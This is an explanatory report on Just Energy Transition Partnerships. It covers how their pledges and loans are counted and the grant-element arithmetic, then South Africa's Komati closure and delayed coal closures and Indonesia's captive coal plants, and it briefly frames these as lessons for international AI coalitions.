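# Just Energy Transition Partnerships: climate finance offered by a club of rich states, and its lessons for AI coalitions

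## What the partnerships are and how their money is counted

A Just Energy Transition Partnership (JETP) is a political agreement in which a group of rich states promises finance to one developing country, and that country commits to a cleaner power system. "Just" refers to the treatment of people who stand to lose from the change, above all coal workers and the towns around the mines and power stations. The agreements promise them retraining, new jobs and other support. South Africa signed the first JETP in November 2021, followed by Indonesia and Vietnam in late 2022 and Senegal in June 2023. The sums announced at signing total about $47 billion.

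The model began in South Africa, where a think tank drafted an early version in 2018. Officials who worked on the South African deal hoped to repeat it in other middle-income countries, but *The Just Energy Transition Partnership Crossroads* (Csanadi and Helmeci, 2025), a Carnegie Endowment paper, found that talks on further partnerships had slowed to a halt.

Some proposals for governing AI depend on the leading states offering computing power, models or money to states with less advanced AI, in return for joining agreements to limit AI risk. The partnerships are a recent and well-documented attempt at a roughly similar bargain.

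### The parties and the four declarations

The developing country in each partnership is called the host. The states making the offer, together with the EU, form the International Partners Group (IPG), whose membership differs from deal to deal. Britain, France, Germany and the EU belong to all four groups. The United States joined the first three, but Csanadi and Helmeci record that it withdrew its commitments to all three in March 2025. Germany now chairs Indonesia's group with Japan, according to *Climate and development partnerships*, a page by the German development ministry (BMZ).

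Multilateral development banks, such as the World Bank and the African Development Bank, also take part. They are owned by many governments and lend to poorer countries for public purposes. In Indonesia and Vietnam, half the money announced for each country was to come through the Glasgow Financial Alliance for Net Zero (GFANZ), a private finance group. Its working group for the Indonesian deal included Citi, HSBC and Deutsche Bank.

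All four founding texts are public. South Africa's is in the South African Presidency's *South Africa establishes a historic international partnership to support a just transition* (2021), and Indonesia's is in the White House's *Joint Statement* (2022). Vietnam's is in the UK government's *Political declaration on establishing the Just Energy Transition Partnership with Viet Nam* (2022), and Senegal's is in the European Commission's *Partenariat pour une transition énergétique juste au Sénégal* (2023), which is in French.

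| Host | Date | Partners at signing | Headline sum | Main target for 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| South Africa | 2 November 2021 | France, Germany, UK, US, EU | About $8.5bn | The most ambitious level the money allows within a national emissions range of 350–420 million tonnes |
| Indonesia | 15 November 2022 | US, Japan, Canada, Denmark, France, Germany, Italy, Norway, UK, EU | $20bn: $10bn from the partners, $10bn private | Power-sector emissions peak at no more than 290 million tonnes; at least 34% of electricity from renewables |
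| Vietnam | 14 December 2022 | UK, US, Japan, Canada, Denmark, France, Germany, Italy, Norway, EU | $15.5bn: $7.75bn from the partners, $7.75bn private | Power-sector emissions peak at no more than 170 million tonnes; at least 47% of electricity from renewables |
| Senegal | 22 June 2023 | France, Germany, UK, Canada, EU | €2.5bn (about $2.7bn) | Renewables reach 40% of installed capacity |

Accounts differ on where Indonesia's partnership began. Csanadi and Helmeci place it at COP27, the UN climate conference then under way in Egypt. But according to the White House's announcement that day, *Indonesia and International Partners Secure Groundbreaking Climate Targets and Associated Financing* (2022), the leaders launched it at an infrastructure event at the G20 summit.

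The targets in the last column measure different things. South Africa's range covers emissions from the whole economy, while Indonesia and Vietnam set ceilings on emissions from electricity alone. Senegal's 40% is a share of capacity, which is what its plants could produce if they all ran at full power. Solar panels and wind turbines do so only part of the time, so 40% of capacity will usually yield well under 40% of the electricity. Senegal also started fairly close to its target. *Just Energy Transition Partnership (JETP) with Senegal* (2025), a factsheet from the German government ministry BMZ, puts the existing share at 30%.

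None of the partnerships has the force of a treaty. The Indonesian and Vietnamese texts both state that they are not binding international agreements, and the Vietnamese text adds that it creates no rights or obligations under international law. The Council of the European Union's *Just Energy Transition Partnership in support of the Just Transition* (2021), a draft of the South African text that EU officials circulated a week before the signing, describes the partnership as a "non-binding instrument". The draft would also have steered South Africa towards 350 million tonnes, the strict end of its target range. In the final version, the governments settled for the most ambitious target possible "to the extent of available resources", which ties South Africa's effort to the partners' money.

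### From declaration to loan

The declaration comes first and sets the headline sum, the target and a period of three to five years for raising the money. Nobody can draw on the money yet. In South Africa's case, the partners made the $8.5 billion subject to later agreement on an investment framework, the use of the funds and the terms of lending. The European Commission's *France, Germany, UK, US and EU launch ground-breaking International Just Energy Transition* (2021), published the same day as the declaration, described the sum simply as an "initial commitment".

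Next the host writes an investment plan, usually with help from a secretariat that the partners fund. The plan sets out what the transition would cost, which reforms it needs and where the partners' money should go. South Africa published its plan on schedule in November 2022. Indonesia's declaration allowed six months, but the plan took twelve. Vietnam was to finish by November 2023, and its prime minister launched the plan on 1 December, according to the EU diplomatic service's *Launch of the Resource Mobilisation Plan for the Just Energy Transition Partnership* (2023). Senegal's declaration allowed twelve months, but Csanadi and Helmeci found no published plan in October 2025, more than two years after the declaration. Indonesia's plan lists $97.2 billion of investment, almost five times the partnership's headline sum.

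The host and the partners use the plan to draw up a list of projects, such as a transmission line or a solar park. Each project then needs its own loan or grant agreement with its own funder, because the partners make no joint offer. France works through its development agency. Germany gives grants through one public body and lends through another, and Britain sends part of its money through the African Development Bank. Each institution has its own rules. Csanadi and Helmeci cite the head of the African Climate Foundation, who named the cost of negotiating with each partner separately as one cause of slow progress.

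### Rewarding an outsider instead of penalising outsiders

Economists have long treated climate change as a problem of free-riding. A country that cuts its emissions pays the whole cost, but most of the benefit goes to other countries, so each government has a reason to leave the cuts to others. Nordhaus (2015), in *Climate Clubs*, estimated that countries acting only in their own interest would set a carbon price at about 12% of the level best for all of them together.

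Nordhaus's remedy was a club, meaning a voluntary group whose members share the cost of something useful and can exclude or penalise those who do not pay. Members of his climate club would each keep a domestic carbon price above an agreed minimum, for example $25 a tonne, and charge a uniform tariff, perhaps 2%, on all imports from non-members. He tested the scheme in a model that divides the world into 15 regions. Without a tariff, every coalition broke down until hardly any region was cutting emissions. With a 2% tariff and a $25 carbon price, all regions joined. At $100 a tonne, even a 10% tariff drew in few members, because meeting the carbon price cost more than facing the tariff.

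A JETP is a club in the loose sense that a few self-selected states act together, but it rewards one chosen outsider instead of penalizing all outsiders. In Nordhaus's model, the penalty is a tariff that benefits the countries that levy it, so they have no reason to stop. The countries that fund a JETP bear the cost of the reward and have to find the money again in each budget. A tariff also gives every non-member a reason to join, whereas a payment to Indonesia doesn't change Pakistan's incentives, except perhaps by giving it a reason to wait for an offer.

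Nordhaus also had another reason to be wary of payments between members. Suppose three regions gain 300 units by cooperating and a majority decides the split. They might agree on 100 each, but two of them could then take 110 each and leave the third with 80, and a majority could overturn any new split in the same way. This argument applies poorly to the JETPs, where nobody votes on dividing a fixed gain. His exception for poor countries is more relevant. He would have excused them from the club's obligations until they reached middle income. The Vietnamese declaration describes Vietnam as a "fast developing lower middle income country", so under his rule Vietnam would have to meet those obligations.

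### Why the rich states chose small deals

The four declarations describe the partnerships as a way of carrying out the Paris Agreement, the 2015 UN climate treaty, but give no reason for working outside the UN's own funds. The reasons have to be inferred from how the deals work and what using those funds would have involved.

One advantage of a small group is speed. UN climate talks need the consent of nearly two hundred governments, and Nordhaus, in *Climate Clubs to Overcome Free-Riding* (Issues in Science and Technology), called the need for unanimity "a recipe for inaction". Only five governments and the EU had to agree on the text of the South African partnership.

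Control probably mattered more. *Just Energy Transition Partnerships* (Karg, Gupta and Chen, 2025) compares the JETPs with the Green Climate Fund, the main UN-linked fund, which has its own board and answers to the annual UN climate conference. In a JETP, only the partners and the host decide. The partners used that freedom to tie 55% of the funds for Indonesia and 20% of those for Vietnam to specific projects, according to *Realizing the Potential of Just Energy Transition Partnerships* (Jain and Bustami, 2025). They could also aim the money at countries that burn a lot of coal, where a dollar might prevent more emissions, while a UN fund has to serve developing countries generally.

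Small deals also let the partners avoid an old dispute about whether climate finance is compensation. Many developing countries regard it as payment for damage from rich countries' past emissions. Jain and Bustami report that the rich states wanted the JETPs to count as support for an energy transition, not as reparations. Countries at the UN also disagree about how much climate finance has been provided. Karg and colleagues note that the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich states, counted $57 billion a year for 2013–14, of which India's finance ministry accepted between $1 billion and $2.2 billion as genuine.

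Publicity was also a factor. Each launch coincided with a summit, and Jain and Bustami think the rush to meet those dates left negotiators too little time to plan how the deals would work.

Three months after the South African signing, Burton (2022), an energy researcher at the University of Cape Town, argued that country deals could not replace money for the multilateral banks or existing promises on adaptation, though she thought they could give high-emitting developing countries a way to change course.

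### Six kinds of finance

A headline sum adds together instruments that differ greatly in what they cost the giver and what they are worth to the host.

A grant is money the host country does not have to repay. A concessional loan must be repaid, but on easier terms than the market offers, such as lower interest, more years to repay, or an initial period without repayments. A market loan carries the rate a commercial lender would charge, so it provides capital but no subsidy. An equity investor buys a share of a project, such as a wind farm, and takes a share of the profit or loss instead of interest.

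Guarantees and export credits are harder to classify. A guarantee is a promise to repay a lender if the borrower fails to, so the guarantor pays nothing unless the borrower defaults. About a fifth of the partners' share for Indonesia is guarantees on World Bank loans. These allow the World Bank to lend Indonesia more than it otherwise would, but Indonesia still owes the full amount. An export credit is a loan or insurance policy from a government agency that helps a foreign buyer purchase goods from that government's own companies. Spain, which is not a member of the partners' group, offered South Africa $1.89 billion in export credits, over 80% of its contribution.

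Some declarations are more open about this mixture than others. Indonesia's lists market-rate loans among the possible instruments, and Senegal's lists export credits. In Vietnam's, the partners promise that their half of the money should cost Vietnam less than borrowing from private investors, a condition that even a small discount would meet. The Council of the European Union's draft for South Africa mentioned "concessional and non-concessional loans". The signed version omitted non-concessional loans but did not rule them out, because the financing "may include but is not limited to" the instruments listed.

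### From pledged to disbursed

Money also passes through stages, and figures for different stages can be easy to confuse. Suppose a partner offers $100 million for a power line. The money is pledged when the leaders announce it. It is allocated when the partner assigns it to a programme, such as grid expansion. It is approved when the lender's board agrees to lend it for that line. The lender and the borrower then sign a loan agreement, and the money is disbursed as the lender pays it out, often over several years as construction proceeds.

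The declarations use the verb "mobilise", which matches none of these stages. The wording is looser still for the private half of the Indonesian and Vietnamese sums, which the banks undertook only to "work to mobilise and facilitate", and only once public money had arrived. Even public money moved slowly from pledge to allocation. A year after the South African declaration, the partners said in a European Commission statement that work to programme the full $8.5 billion would continue "in coming months".

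Disbursement is the strictest test, but it undervalues guarantees, which can be effective without any payment. It also doesn't show whether the money is additional, meaning that the host would not have received it anyway under another name. The partners promised Senegal "new and additional" finance. Jain and Bustami found that the headline amounts for the JETPs as a group included some money that donors had allocated before the announcements.

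### The grant element of a loan

A concessional loan is part loan and part gift. The standard measure of the gift is the grant element, which is the face value of the loan minus the present value of the repayments, divided by the face value.

For example, a $100 million loan might charge 2% interest a year, with the whole principal due after ten years. The borrower would pay $2 million in interest each year and then repay the $100 million, for a total of $120 million. A later payment is a lighter burden than the same payment today, so the calculation discounts each payment, here at 6% a year as a stand-in for the market rate.

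- Ten interest payments of $2 million are worth $14.72 million today (2 × 7.36, where 7.36 is the present value of $1 a year for ten years at 6%).
- The final $100 million is worth $55.84 million today (100 ÷ 1.06¹⁰).
- Together the repayments are worth about $70.6 million, so the grant element is (100 − 70.6) ÷ 100, or about 29%.

A market loan would cost $6 million a year in interest, and this one costs $2 million. The gift is the $4 million the borrower saves each year for ten years, which is worth $29.4 million today.

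The grant element depends heavily on the discount rate. For the same loan it is 16% at a discount rate of 4% and 40% at 8%, so a lender who wants to look generous will prefer a high rate. It also depends on the repayment schedule. If the borrower repays the principal in ten equal yearly instalments, it has the cheap money for less time, and the grant element at a 6% discount rate falls to about 18%.

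Suppose one partner offers this loan plus a $10 million grant, and another offers a $50 million grant. The first offer has a face value of $110 million, more than twice the second, but its gift portion is $39.4 million, which is $10.6 million less than the second. If the first partner adds a $100 million loan at the market rate of 6%, the face value of its offer rises to $210 million and the gift portion stays at $39.4 million.

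The face value still matters to a host that needs cash to build power lines and cannot easily borrow it elsewhere. Such a host may face a market rate well above 6%, which makes the loan worth more to it. But it still has to repay the $100 million, and if the loan is in dollars and its own currency falls, the repayments will cost it more than calculated.

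## South Africa: the first partnership and its coal plants

A 2018 draft proposal by Meridian Economics, a Cape Town advisory firm, became the model for the partnerships. Under the proposal, rich countries would lend to South Africa below the market rate, and South Africa would close coal-fired power stations sooner than it had planned. Part of the interest it saved would go to the workers and towns that depended on the stations. According to Csanadi and Helmeci, Meridian's modelling showed that early closures could avoid a gigatonne of carbon emissions for less than the market price of carbon.

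### From loan proposal to declaration

*The role of transition finance for mitigation* (Tyler 2020), a presentation for Meridian, listed the parts of the deal. The government and Eskom, the state-owned electricity company, would commit to a faster timetable for phasing down coal. Climate funders would give Eskom new loans on easy terms. If Eskom fell behind the timetable, the lenders could adjust the interest rate or withdraw the money. Some of the value of these loans would go into a Just Transition Fund for affected workers and communities.

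UCT News (2020) reported on a case study that put the whole transaction at $11 billion, including about $4 billion in concessional loans. If those loans cost three percentage points less than market loans, for example, they would free $120 million a year for the fund while the full $4 billion was outstanding. According to the study, speed was essential to attracting climate finance. South Africa's electricity plan included 1,500 megawatts (MW) of new coal but already set closing dates for old coal stations, so paying to close them on those dates would have achieved nothing extra.

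President Cyril Ramaphosa presented the idea at a UN climate summit in September 2019. A year later Tyler warned that the opportunity would probably pass after COP26, the UN climate conference at the end of 2021. Meridian released a fuller study in September 2021, while climate envoys from the future partners were visiting the country. Daily Maverick (2021) reported that Meridian by then wanted a deal between governments, with a body such as the Climate Investment Funds (CIF), a multilateral fund linked to the World Bank, as intermediary. Eskom had its own, simpler plan, which Mining Weekly's *Worth exploring* described as mainly a request for green infrastructure finance to build grid lines and repurpose old coal sites.

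The governments signed their declaration five weeks after Meridian's study came out. They kept the idea of a deal between states but left out Tyler's coal timetable and her remedies for missing it. The partners offered $8.5 billion, and South Africa promised to be as ambitious as the money would allow. Nothing in the declaration would make Eskom's loans more expensive if it kept a coal station open longer than expected.

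### An old coal fleet and an insolvent utility

According to Csanadi and Helmeci, South Africa's coal stations were about forty years old on average, compared with about ten years in Indonesia. An owner who shuts a station early loses the income from its remaining years. A forty-year-old station has few years left and may need expensive repairs to last that long, so compensating its owner costs relatively little. One state company ran almost all the stations, so the partners could negotiate with one government instead of many private owners.

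Eskom's finances gave the government its own reason to want a deal. At the time of Meridian's 2021 study, the company owed more than R400 billion and could not service the debt without help from the National Treasury, which had put in R56 billion the year before, according to Mining Weekly's *‘Just Transition Transaction’ can unlock fiscal space for South Africa’s low-carbon shift*. Meridian therefore proposed that the Treasury borrow the money. The Treasury already intended to raise 9% to 15% of its needs as long-term dollar debt. If part of that came as cheap 25-year loans from the partners, the country would save interest without borrowing more than planned.

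The same weakness made closures harder. Eskom's stations broke down often, and a government that cannot supply enough electricity is reluctant to shut any of them.

### Two plans and a larger total

South Africa's investment plan of November 2022 covered 2023 to 2027 and put the cost of the transition at R1.5 trillion, or about $98 billion. The partners' original $8.5 billion was less than a tenth of that. Besides coal stations, the plan included electric vehicles, municipal services, training, and green hydrogen (hydrogen made with renewable electricity).

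The government then wrote an implementation plan, which the cabinet approved in November 2023, according to an official reply published by People's Assembly, a parliamentary monitoring site. A project management unit in the Presidency runs it. This second plan added energy efficiency and moving freight from road to rail. Both were plausible uses of climate money, but they also made it easier for the partnership to report progress without closing a coal station.

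The offer grew as well. Denmark and the Netherlands joined the partners' group in 2023, while Spain, Canada and Switzerland made commitments without joining. Germany raised its commitment several times. Even after the United States left in early 2025, the total was well above the original $8.5 billion.

### Commitments and allocations by partner

South Africa's Presidential Climate Commission, which advises the government on climate policy, held a meeting on the partnership's progress in May 2026. *Unprepared projects hold back climate finance*, Molelekwa's article for the investigative outlet Oxpeckers, reported the funding figures presented there. The percentages below are allocations divided by commitments, and the row for other funders is the totals minus the amounts for the named funders.

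| Funder | Committed | Allocated | Share allocated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Germany | $2.68bn | $2.68bn | 100% |
| World Bank | $1bn | $1bn | 100% |
| France | $1.08bn | $760m | 70% |
| UK | $1.83bn | $347m | 19% |
| Climate Investment Funds | $2.6bn | $50m | 2% |
| Spain | $2.28bn | $3m | 0.1% |
| Other funders | About $2.5bn | About $1bn | About 40% |
| Total | Almost $14bn | About $5.8bn | 41% |

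Molelekwa gives France's share as 42%, but $760 million is 70% of France's $1.08 billion commitment. The calculation may have used Britain's $1.83 billion commitment by mistake, since $760 million is 42% of that.

The official figures support the overall commitment, but the amount allocated is less clear. The International Partners Group's *IPG Spending Progress Update* (2025), dated 3 December, puts total pledges at $13.7 billion and allocations at about $3.8 billion, and refers readers to the project management unit's finance register for a breakdown. If both allocation figures are correct, the total rose by $2 billion in about five months. Some of that increase may reflect better record-keeping, because the unit was still adding investments to the register at the end of 2025. Mudau, an adviser at the climate think tank E3G, gives a slightly higher figure of $6.12 billion allocated out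 of more than $14 billion.

Spain and the Climate Investment Funds (CIF) account for well over half of the money still unallocated. Most of Spain's contribution is export credit, so it depends on South African orders for Spanish goods. The CIF money is for closing coal power stations. Much of Britain's contribution is a £1.3 billion guarantee for loans from the African Development Bank, which first has to find suitable projects.

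Germany and the World Bank had an easier route because much of their money went into policy loans, which support a set of reforms and are paid directly to the government. The lender doesn't have to wait for anyone to design a solar park or a transmission line. The World Bank allocated its entire commitment to policy loans. Germany has made several, but it also funds individual projects, such as work on Cape Town's grid, for which it lent the city €150 million.

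Like Meridian's 2021 scheme, these policy loans let the Treasury borrow cheaply from abroad. But Meridian wanted lenders to get a faster coal phase-out in return, whereas the partners describe their loans as support for grid expansion and a competitive electricity market.

It's also unclear how much of this lending depended on a JETP. In July 2026 the World Bank made its fourth separate policy loan to South Africa since 2022. Burger (2026), in *World Bank facility extended to support water, sanitation sector reforms*, put it at $1.5 billion and said its new focus was water and sanitation, with further support for electricity and freight reforms. Since the Bank lends so regularly for reform in several sectors, it might well have lent for electricity reform without a JETP.

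### What the partners have paid

The figures for actual payments are older and less precise. In its *IPG Spending Progress Update* (November 2024), the International Partners Group reported that it had spent about $2 billion of a $9.3 billion pledge, or just over a fifth, three years after the declaration. It did not define "spent". The update mentions policy loans that Germany and France had paid out in 2023, but also a €400 million French loan signed in November 2024, so the $2 billion may include money that had not yet reached South Africa.

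Most of the rest was loans to the state, along with $1.6 billion in commercial loans and equity from the partners' development finance institutions. The partners said this money depended on a supply of projects ready for investment. The other partnerships have also been short of such projects.

The partners' update a year later gave a total for allocations but not for spending. Payments by May 2026 were probably between the 2024 figure of $2 billion and the $5.8 billion allocated, too wide a range to show whether the pace has improved. Better accounts may come from the International Climate Initiative's project *Accelerating implementation of South Africa’s Just Energy Transition Investment Plan (JET IP)*, which runs from 2026 to 2028 and will pay for a national investments register and three years of evaluations.

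Grants moved faster than the large loans. By mid-2024 the funders had allocated $613 million of the $821 million they had pledged in grants, according to Engineering News' *$613m in JET-IP grants allocated to projects, Presidency reports*. But only about $150 million of the grants allocated by November 2024 went to what the partners call "Just" projects, such as creating non-coal jobs in coal areas. The Presidential Climate Commission has estimated that South Africa needs at least $10 billion over three decades for a just transition.

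### Komati

Komati is a coal-fired power station in Mpumalanga, the eastern province that has most of the country's coal mines and its largest power stations. The station's last unit shut down in October 2022, less than a year after the declaration, and Komati became the test case for the "just" part of the partnership.

The partnership did not cause Komati's closure, however. *Komati Power Station R&R status update* (Pillay, 2024) traces the station's history from construction in 1956. Eskom mothballed all its units in 1990, returned them to commercial operation by 2013 and decided in 2017 to phase out the station. The plan to reuse the site came only in 2021. Eskom managers later told members of parliament that the ageing equipment had become too expensive to maintain and that they also had to meet environmental standards (Parliament of South Africa, 2025).

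Much of what went wrong happened because Eskom had been switching off generators for several years before anyone had a plan for the people around them. In a discussion reported by the Mail & Guardian, one participant recalled that the idea of a renewable energy transition "came into play at the tail end". Another blamed a lack of consultation above all.

The World Bank provided $497 million, separately from the main JETP funds, to decommission Komati and convert the site. In January 2024 Eskom still predicted that the conversion would create many temporary and permanent jobs within five years. Energize's *Eskom pressed on Komati closure impact, promises phased transition* reported that when members of parliament visited in March 2025, the replacement projects were late and the delay was adding to the community's economic strain.

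The committee returned in November 2026, four years after the closure. APO Group's *South Africa electricity committee scrutinizes Komati power station decommissioning progress* (2026), a statement issued for the committee, records members' concern that little had changed since the previous visit. They questioned whether Eskom had shut the station without a properly timed plan to replace the lost economic activity. Eskom's managers conceded that Komati had not been an ideal model and promised to apply its lessons elsewhere.

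South African unions had championed a just transition long before the JETP. At Komati, union representatives asked the committee to stop Eskom from shutting any other coal station until the new project there was fully working and had produced visible economic benefits. This demanding condition would reverse the usual order, in which a company closes a plant and then redevelops the land. Ntombifuthi Tshabalala, an economist at the research institute Trade and Industrial Policy Strategies, made a similar point about timing to Molelekwa. She argued that if anyone had worked on diversifying the local economy before Komati closed, plans for new work would already have been in place.

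### The postponed closures

Other stations were due to close after Komati. But the investment plan came out during a period of severe load-shedding, the rotating power cuts that Eskom imposes when it cannot meet demand. In March 2023, sixteen months after the declaration, South Africa told the partners that it wanted to delay closing some coal units, according to Bloomberg's *South Africa pushes to delay coal plant closures* (2023), citing people familiar with the discussions.

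Eskom later postponed the closure of five stations until 2030. Mining Weekly's *Eskom provides update on coal plants* called this a significant change of strategy that South Africa would have to account for in its next climate target. Three of the five stations, Camden, Grootvlei and Hendrina, had a combined capacity of 4.5 gigawatts (GW). Eskom's chief executive, Dan Marokane, told an industry conference in May 2024 that the company did not want to be "made vulnerable by early shutting down of those stations" (Argus, *South Africa's Eskom prolongs three coal-fired plants*, 2024).

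Marokane acknowledged that the delay could affect the government's commitments and some of the money set aside for closures. He said Eskom had explained its reasons to the partners and "they've all understood this", according to Power Technology. The partners' overall offer kept growing as the closures were delayed.

By July 2025 Eskom had separated its transition plan from the closure timetable altogether. It told the parliamentary committee that it would make the best use of its coal stations while adding clean capacity, according to APO Group's *Portfolio Committee on Electricity Highlights Job Risks* (2025). Under this plan, renewable projects could go ahead whether or not a coal station closed, whereas Meridian's proposal used cheap loans to pay for earlier closures.

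The power cuts then eased. By April 2026 Eskom had gone 341 days without load-shedding, the Parliament of South Africa (2026) reported. That weakened the original case for delaying coal closures. South Africa's latest electricity plan called for closing 8 GW of coal capacity by 2030, about a fifth of the fleet, and replacing it with 6 GW of gas-fired plants. But in May 2026 the gas projects were behind schedule and tied up in legal processes, so the coal stations were likely to run longer again, according to Mining Weekly (2026).

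Signs that South Africa would keep using coal for a long time continued to appear through the year. In *Eskom flags further coal-closure delays ahead of official update*, Creamer (2026) reported that eight coal stations had won limited exemptions from emission standards and that Marokane would set out an approach to closures beyond 2030. In *Ramokgopa warns SA's energy future will continue to depend heavily on coal*, Patel (2026) reported that the electricity minister expected heavy dependence on coal to continue but was also concerned about emissions. After the campaign group Open Secrets published previously undisclosed Eskom coal supply contracts in November, Scher (2026) argued in *Behind Eskom’s coal contracts lie costly commitments* that the contracts revealed interests in delaying the move away from coal.

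The partners' offer was badly matched to these pressures. Power cuts immediately hurt a government and the whole economy, while the reward for closing a station was a somewhat cheaper loan. Larger loans also could not replace a station's power on the day it shut, unless someone had started building new capacity years earlier.

### The coal-closure money

The Climate Investment Funds made the largest single contribution to the 2022 investment plan and reserved it for moving South Africa off coal. Because this contribution was the closest in the package to Meridian's original purpose, it was also the most exposed to Eskom's change of timetable.

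South Africa had to update its coal plan before it could receive the money. The fund's committee approved the new version only in June 2025, after American objections had delayed it, according to the UK government's *12-month Just Energy Transition Partnership leaders’ update 2025* (2025). In December 2025 officials were still finalising the list of activities, and by May 2026 the fund had allocated just $50 million of its $2.6 billion. Eskom's postponements and the American objections both contributed to the delay, and their effects are hard to separate.

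The closures also affect the country's climate target. The partners and the project unit now accept that South Africa will miss the lower end of its 2030 range, but still see a credible way to stay under the upper limit of 420 million tonnes. In October 2025 the government set a range of 320–380 million tonnes for 2035, higher than the Presidential Climate Commission had recommended.

### Electricity reform

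The partnership's defenders point mainly to changes in the electricity system. For decades Eskom generated most of the country's power, owned the transmission grid and sold the electricity. A law that took effect in January 2025 opens the market to competition. The regulator has licensed ten electricity traders and, in November 2025, approved a market operator's licence for the new national transmission company formed out of Eskom. Officials set April 2026 as the start date for a wholesale market, where generators would compete to sell power.

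The grid is an equally important part of the reform, because a wind farm without a connection cannot replace a coal station. South Africa plans to build more than 14,000 kilometres of transmission lines in a decade. In July 2025 it began selecting private companies for the first 1,164 kilometres, and a guarantee facility backed by the World Bank is meant to reduce their lenders' risk. Eskom's finances have also recovered somewhat, and in September 2025 the company announced its first profit since the 2017 financial year.

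Mudau counts such reforms among the partnership's early successes, along with a credible national plan and sustained political attention, but she notes that domestic policy is driving the reforms. The partners have contributed policy loans and expert advice. Denmark has advised on running an electricity market, and Germany has supported the market operator and consultations on the trading rules. A government facing years of power cuts had strong reasons to reform without this help, so it is more plausible that the partners sped up the reforms than that they caused them.

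Eskom has also resisted some of the changes. It went to court over five of the ten trading licences, but later suspended the case and joined the groups writing the trading rules. BLSA (2026), a business association that tracks South African reforms, found in its mid-2026 review that Eskom was resisting its own break-up and slowing reform in other ways. Its October review was more encouraging because economic reforms had lifted BLSA's completion index to a record high.

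Private investment in clean energy has begun to reach Mpumalanga, the coal province. SAnews' *Just Energy Transition gathering pace and creating opportunity* (2026) reported that Ramaphosa praised a new 155 MW wind farm there, the first phase of a planned 900 MW cluster of wind, solar and batteries. He presented it as proof that South African companies, as well as foreign investors, were paying for clean energy. The developer is a subsidiary of the mining company Seriti Resources, and the wind farm will supply electricity to Seriti's coal mines.

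### Consultation and the municipal programme

The Presidential Climate Commission is the best argument that South Africa makes decisions about the partnership fairly. Its members come from government, business, unions and civil society. Csanadi and Helmeci credit it with bringing a wide range of people into the discussion and with publishing a critical assessment of the government's investment plan in May 2023. Thandile Zonke, one of its commissioners, told Molelekwa that officials must keep consulting communities once projects begin and should not assume they already know what people need.

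However, the commission can only advise. The government set a weaker 2035 climate target than the commission recommended, and the commission's consultations do not fund the new businesses that a town like Komati needs. The consultations have at least kept the failures there in public view. In November 2025, provincial officials and environmental groups joined a discussion the commission held in Belém, Brazil, about what went wrong at Komati.

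A newer programme tackles a financial problem in the same region. Municipalities buy electricity from Eskom and resell it to residents. Many lose power and water through faulty networks, fail to collect what customers owe and fall behind on their own bills. Their debts threaten Eskom's recovery. Lenders will not finance repairs for municipalities with poor credit, so the losses continue.

The Treasury's Municipal Utility Reform Programme, launched in November 2025, gets around this by having the Treasury borrow on the municipalities' behalf. The state-owned Development Bank of Southern Africa will receive the money and hire companies to do the work. The programme covers four municipalities in Mpumalanga (Lekwa, Mbombela, Govan Mbeki and Emalahleni), which are to reduce losses, repair infrastructure and collect more of their revenue.

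In July 2026 the African Development Bank approved a $400 million loan for the programme, with a British guarantee, according to SAnews' *Mpumalanga Municipal Utility Reform Programme receives $400 million boost* (2026). If the partners count the full amount as a British contribution on top of the May figures, Britain's allocated share will rise from 19% to about 41%. The bank will release the money later, as the municipalities meet targets for public services and utility performance, according to Bloomberg's *UK backs $400m AfDB loan for South Africa climate push* (2026).

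## Indonesia: the largest pledge and the cancelled closure of Cirebon-1

Indonesia's $20 billion partnership is the largest of the four. The country's coal plants are much younger than South Africa's, and private companies own many of them. These companies sell electricity to PLN, the state-owned power company, under contracts that can run for 30 years, so closing a plant early also requires an agreement with its owners and their banks.

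### The 2022 targets and the 2023 plan

In the joint statement of November 2022, which the White House published, the governments set a ceiling of 290 million tonnes on carbon dioxide emissions from Indonesia's power sector in 2030. That was about a fifth below the 357 million tonnes they expected without the partnership. Emissions would fall to net zero by 2050. Indonesia also agreed to freeze its list of planned coal plants for the public grid.

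These targets covered all electricity, including the power that factories generate for themselves. A year later, JETP Indonesia's *Comprehensive Investment and Policy Plan* (2023) narrowed them to the public grid. The grid was to emit no more than 250 million tonnes in 2030 and get 44% of its electricity from renewables, compared with 34% in the original target.

The new ceiling is stricter than the original limit only if off-grid plants emit less than 40 million tonnes. *Lessons Learned and Key Recommendations to Decarbonize Captive Power Plant in Industry* (Muhammad 2025), a presentation for the Jakarta think tank IESR, put their emissions at about 131 million tonnes in 2024. If they stayed at that level and the grid reached its ceiling, the total would be 381 million tonnes, which is 91 million above the original limit and more than the governments had forecast without any partnership.

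The renewables target has a similar problem. Off-grid plants burn mostly coal and gas, so leaving them out raises the renewable share without any new renewable capacity. If they produced 23% of Indonesia's electricity, for example, and none of it was renewable, 44% of grid power would equal 34% of all power. Indonesia is far from either target. Renewables supplied 15.75% of generation in December 2025, according to Yustika and Iyer (2026), in *Building credibility in Indonesia's energy transition*, a briefing for the Institute for Energy Economics and Financial Analysis.

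Most of the investment in the 2023 plan was for new supply. The plan included up to $49.2 billion for renewables that can run on demand, such as hydropower and geothermal plants, $25.7 billion for solar and wind, and $19.7 billion for transmission. Closing some coal plants early and adapting others to run more flexibly would cost up to $2.4 billion.

### Captive coal

A factory or industrial park builds a captive power plant for its own use, usually without a connection to the public grid. In Indonesia, many captive plants burn coal to power nickel smelters. Nickel is used in stainless steel and electric car batteries, so some of this coal use serves the clean energy industry.

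The fleet of captive plants grew quickly, and the government knew little about its size. Climate Action Tracker's *Policies & action* (2023) attributed a rise of more than 20% in Indonesia's emissions in 2022 mainly to new captive plants. Experts working on the partnership's investment plan uncovered the scale of the problem. Their finding may be the most useful analysis the partnership has produced. The governments responded by removing captive plants from the targets.

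The official explanation was that the original targets had become unrealistic. According to JETP Indonesia, meeting them would have required building solar, wind and transmission extremely rapidly within six years "if current plans for captive coal capacity are unaltered". A Reuters source said in The Jakarta Post's *Indonesia to omit private coal power plants from its JETP investment plan* (2023) that officials were leaving those plans unaltered because they needed more time to work out how to protect the nickel smelters.

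Even the 2022 statement set only weak conditions on captive coal. Indonesia promised to look for cleaner alternatives that cost about the same or less, could supply constant power and took no longer to build. Its ban on new coal plants also exempts captive plants that commit to cutting emissions by 35% within ten years of operation, according to a Reuters report carried by the radio station WSAU.

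The partnership's secretariat promised a separate study of captive power and finished it two years later. Reuters reported the study's main findings in December 2025. Captive capacity reached 25.9 gigawatts (GW) in 2024, more than 75% of it coal, and almost 11 GW more was in development. Cleaning up the sector would take an estimated $31 billion of investment by 2030, more than the whole partnership has promised.

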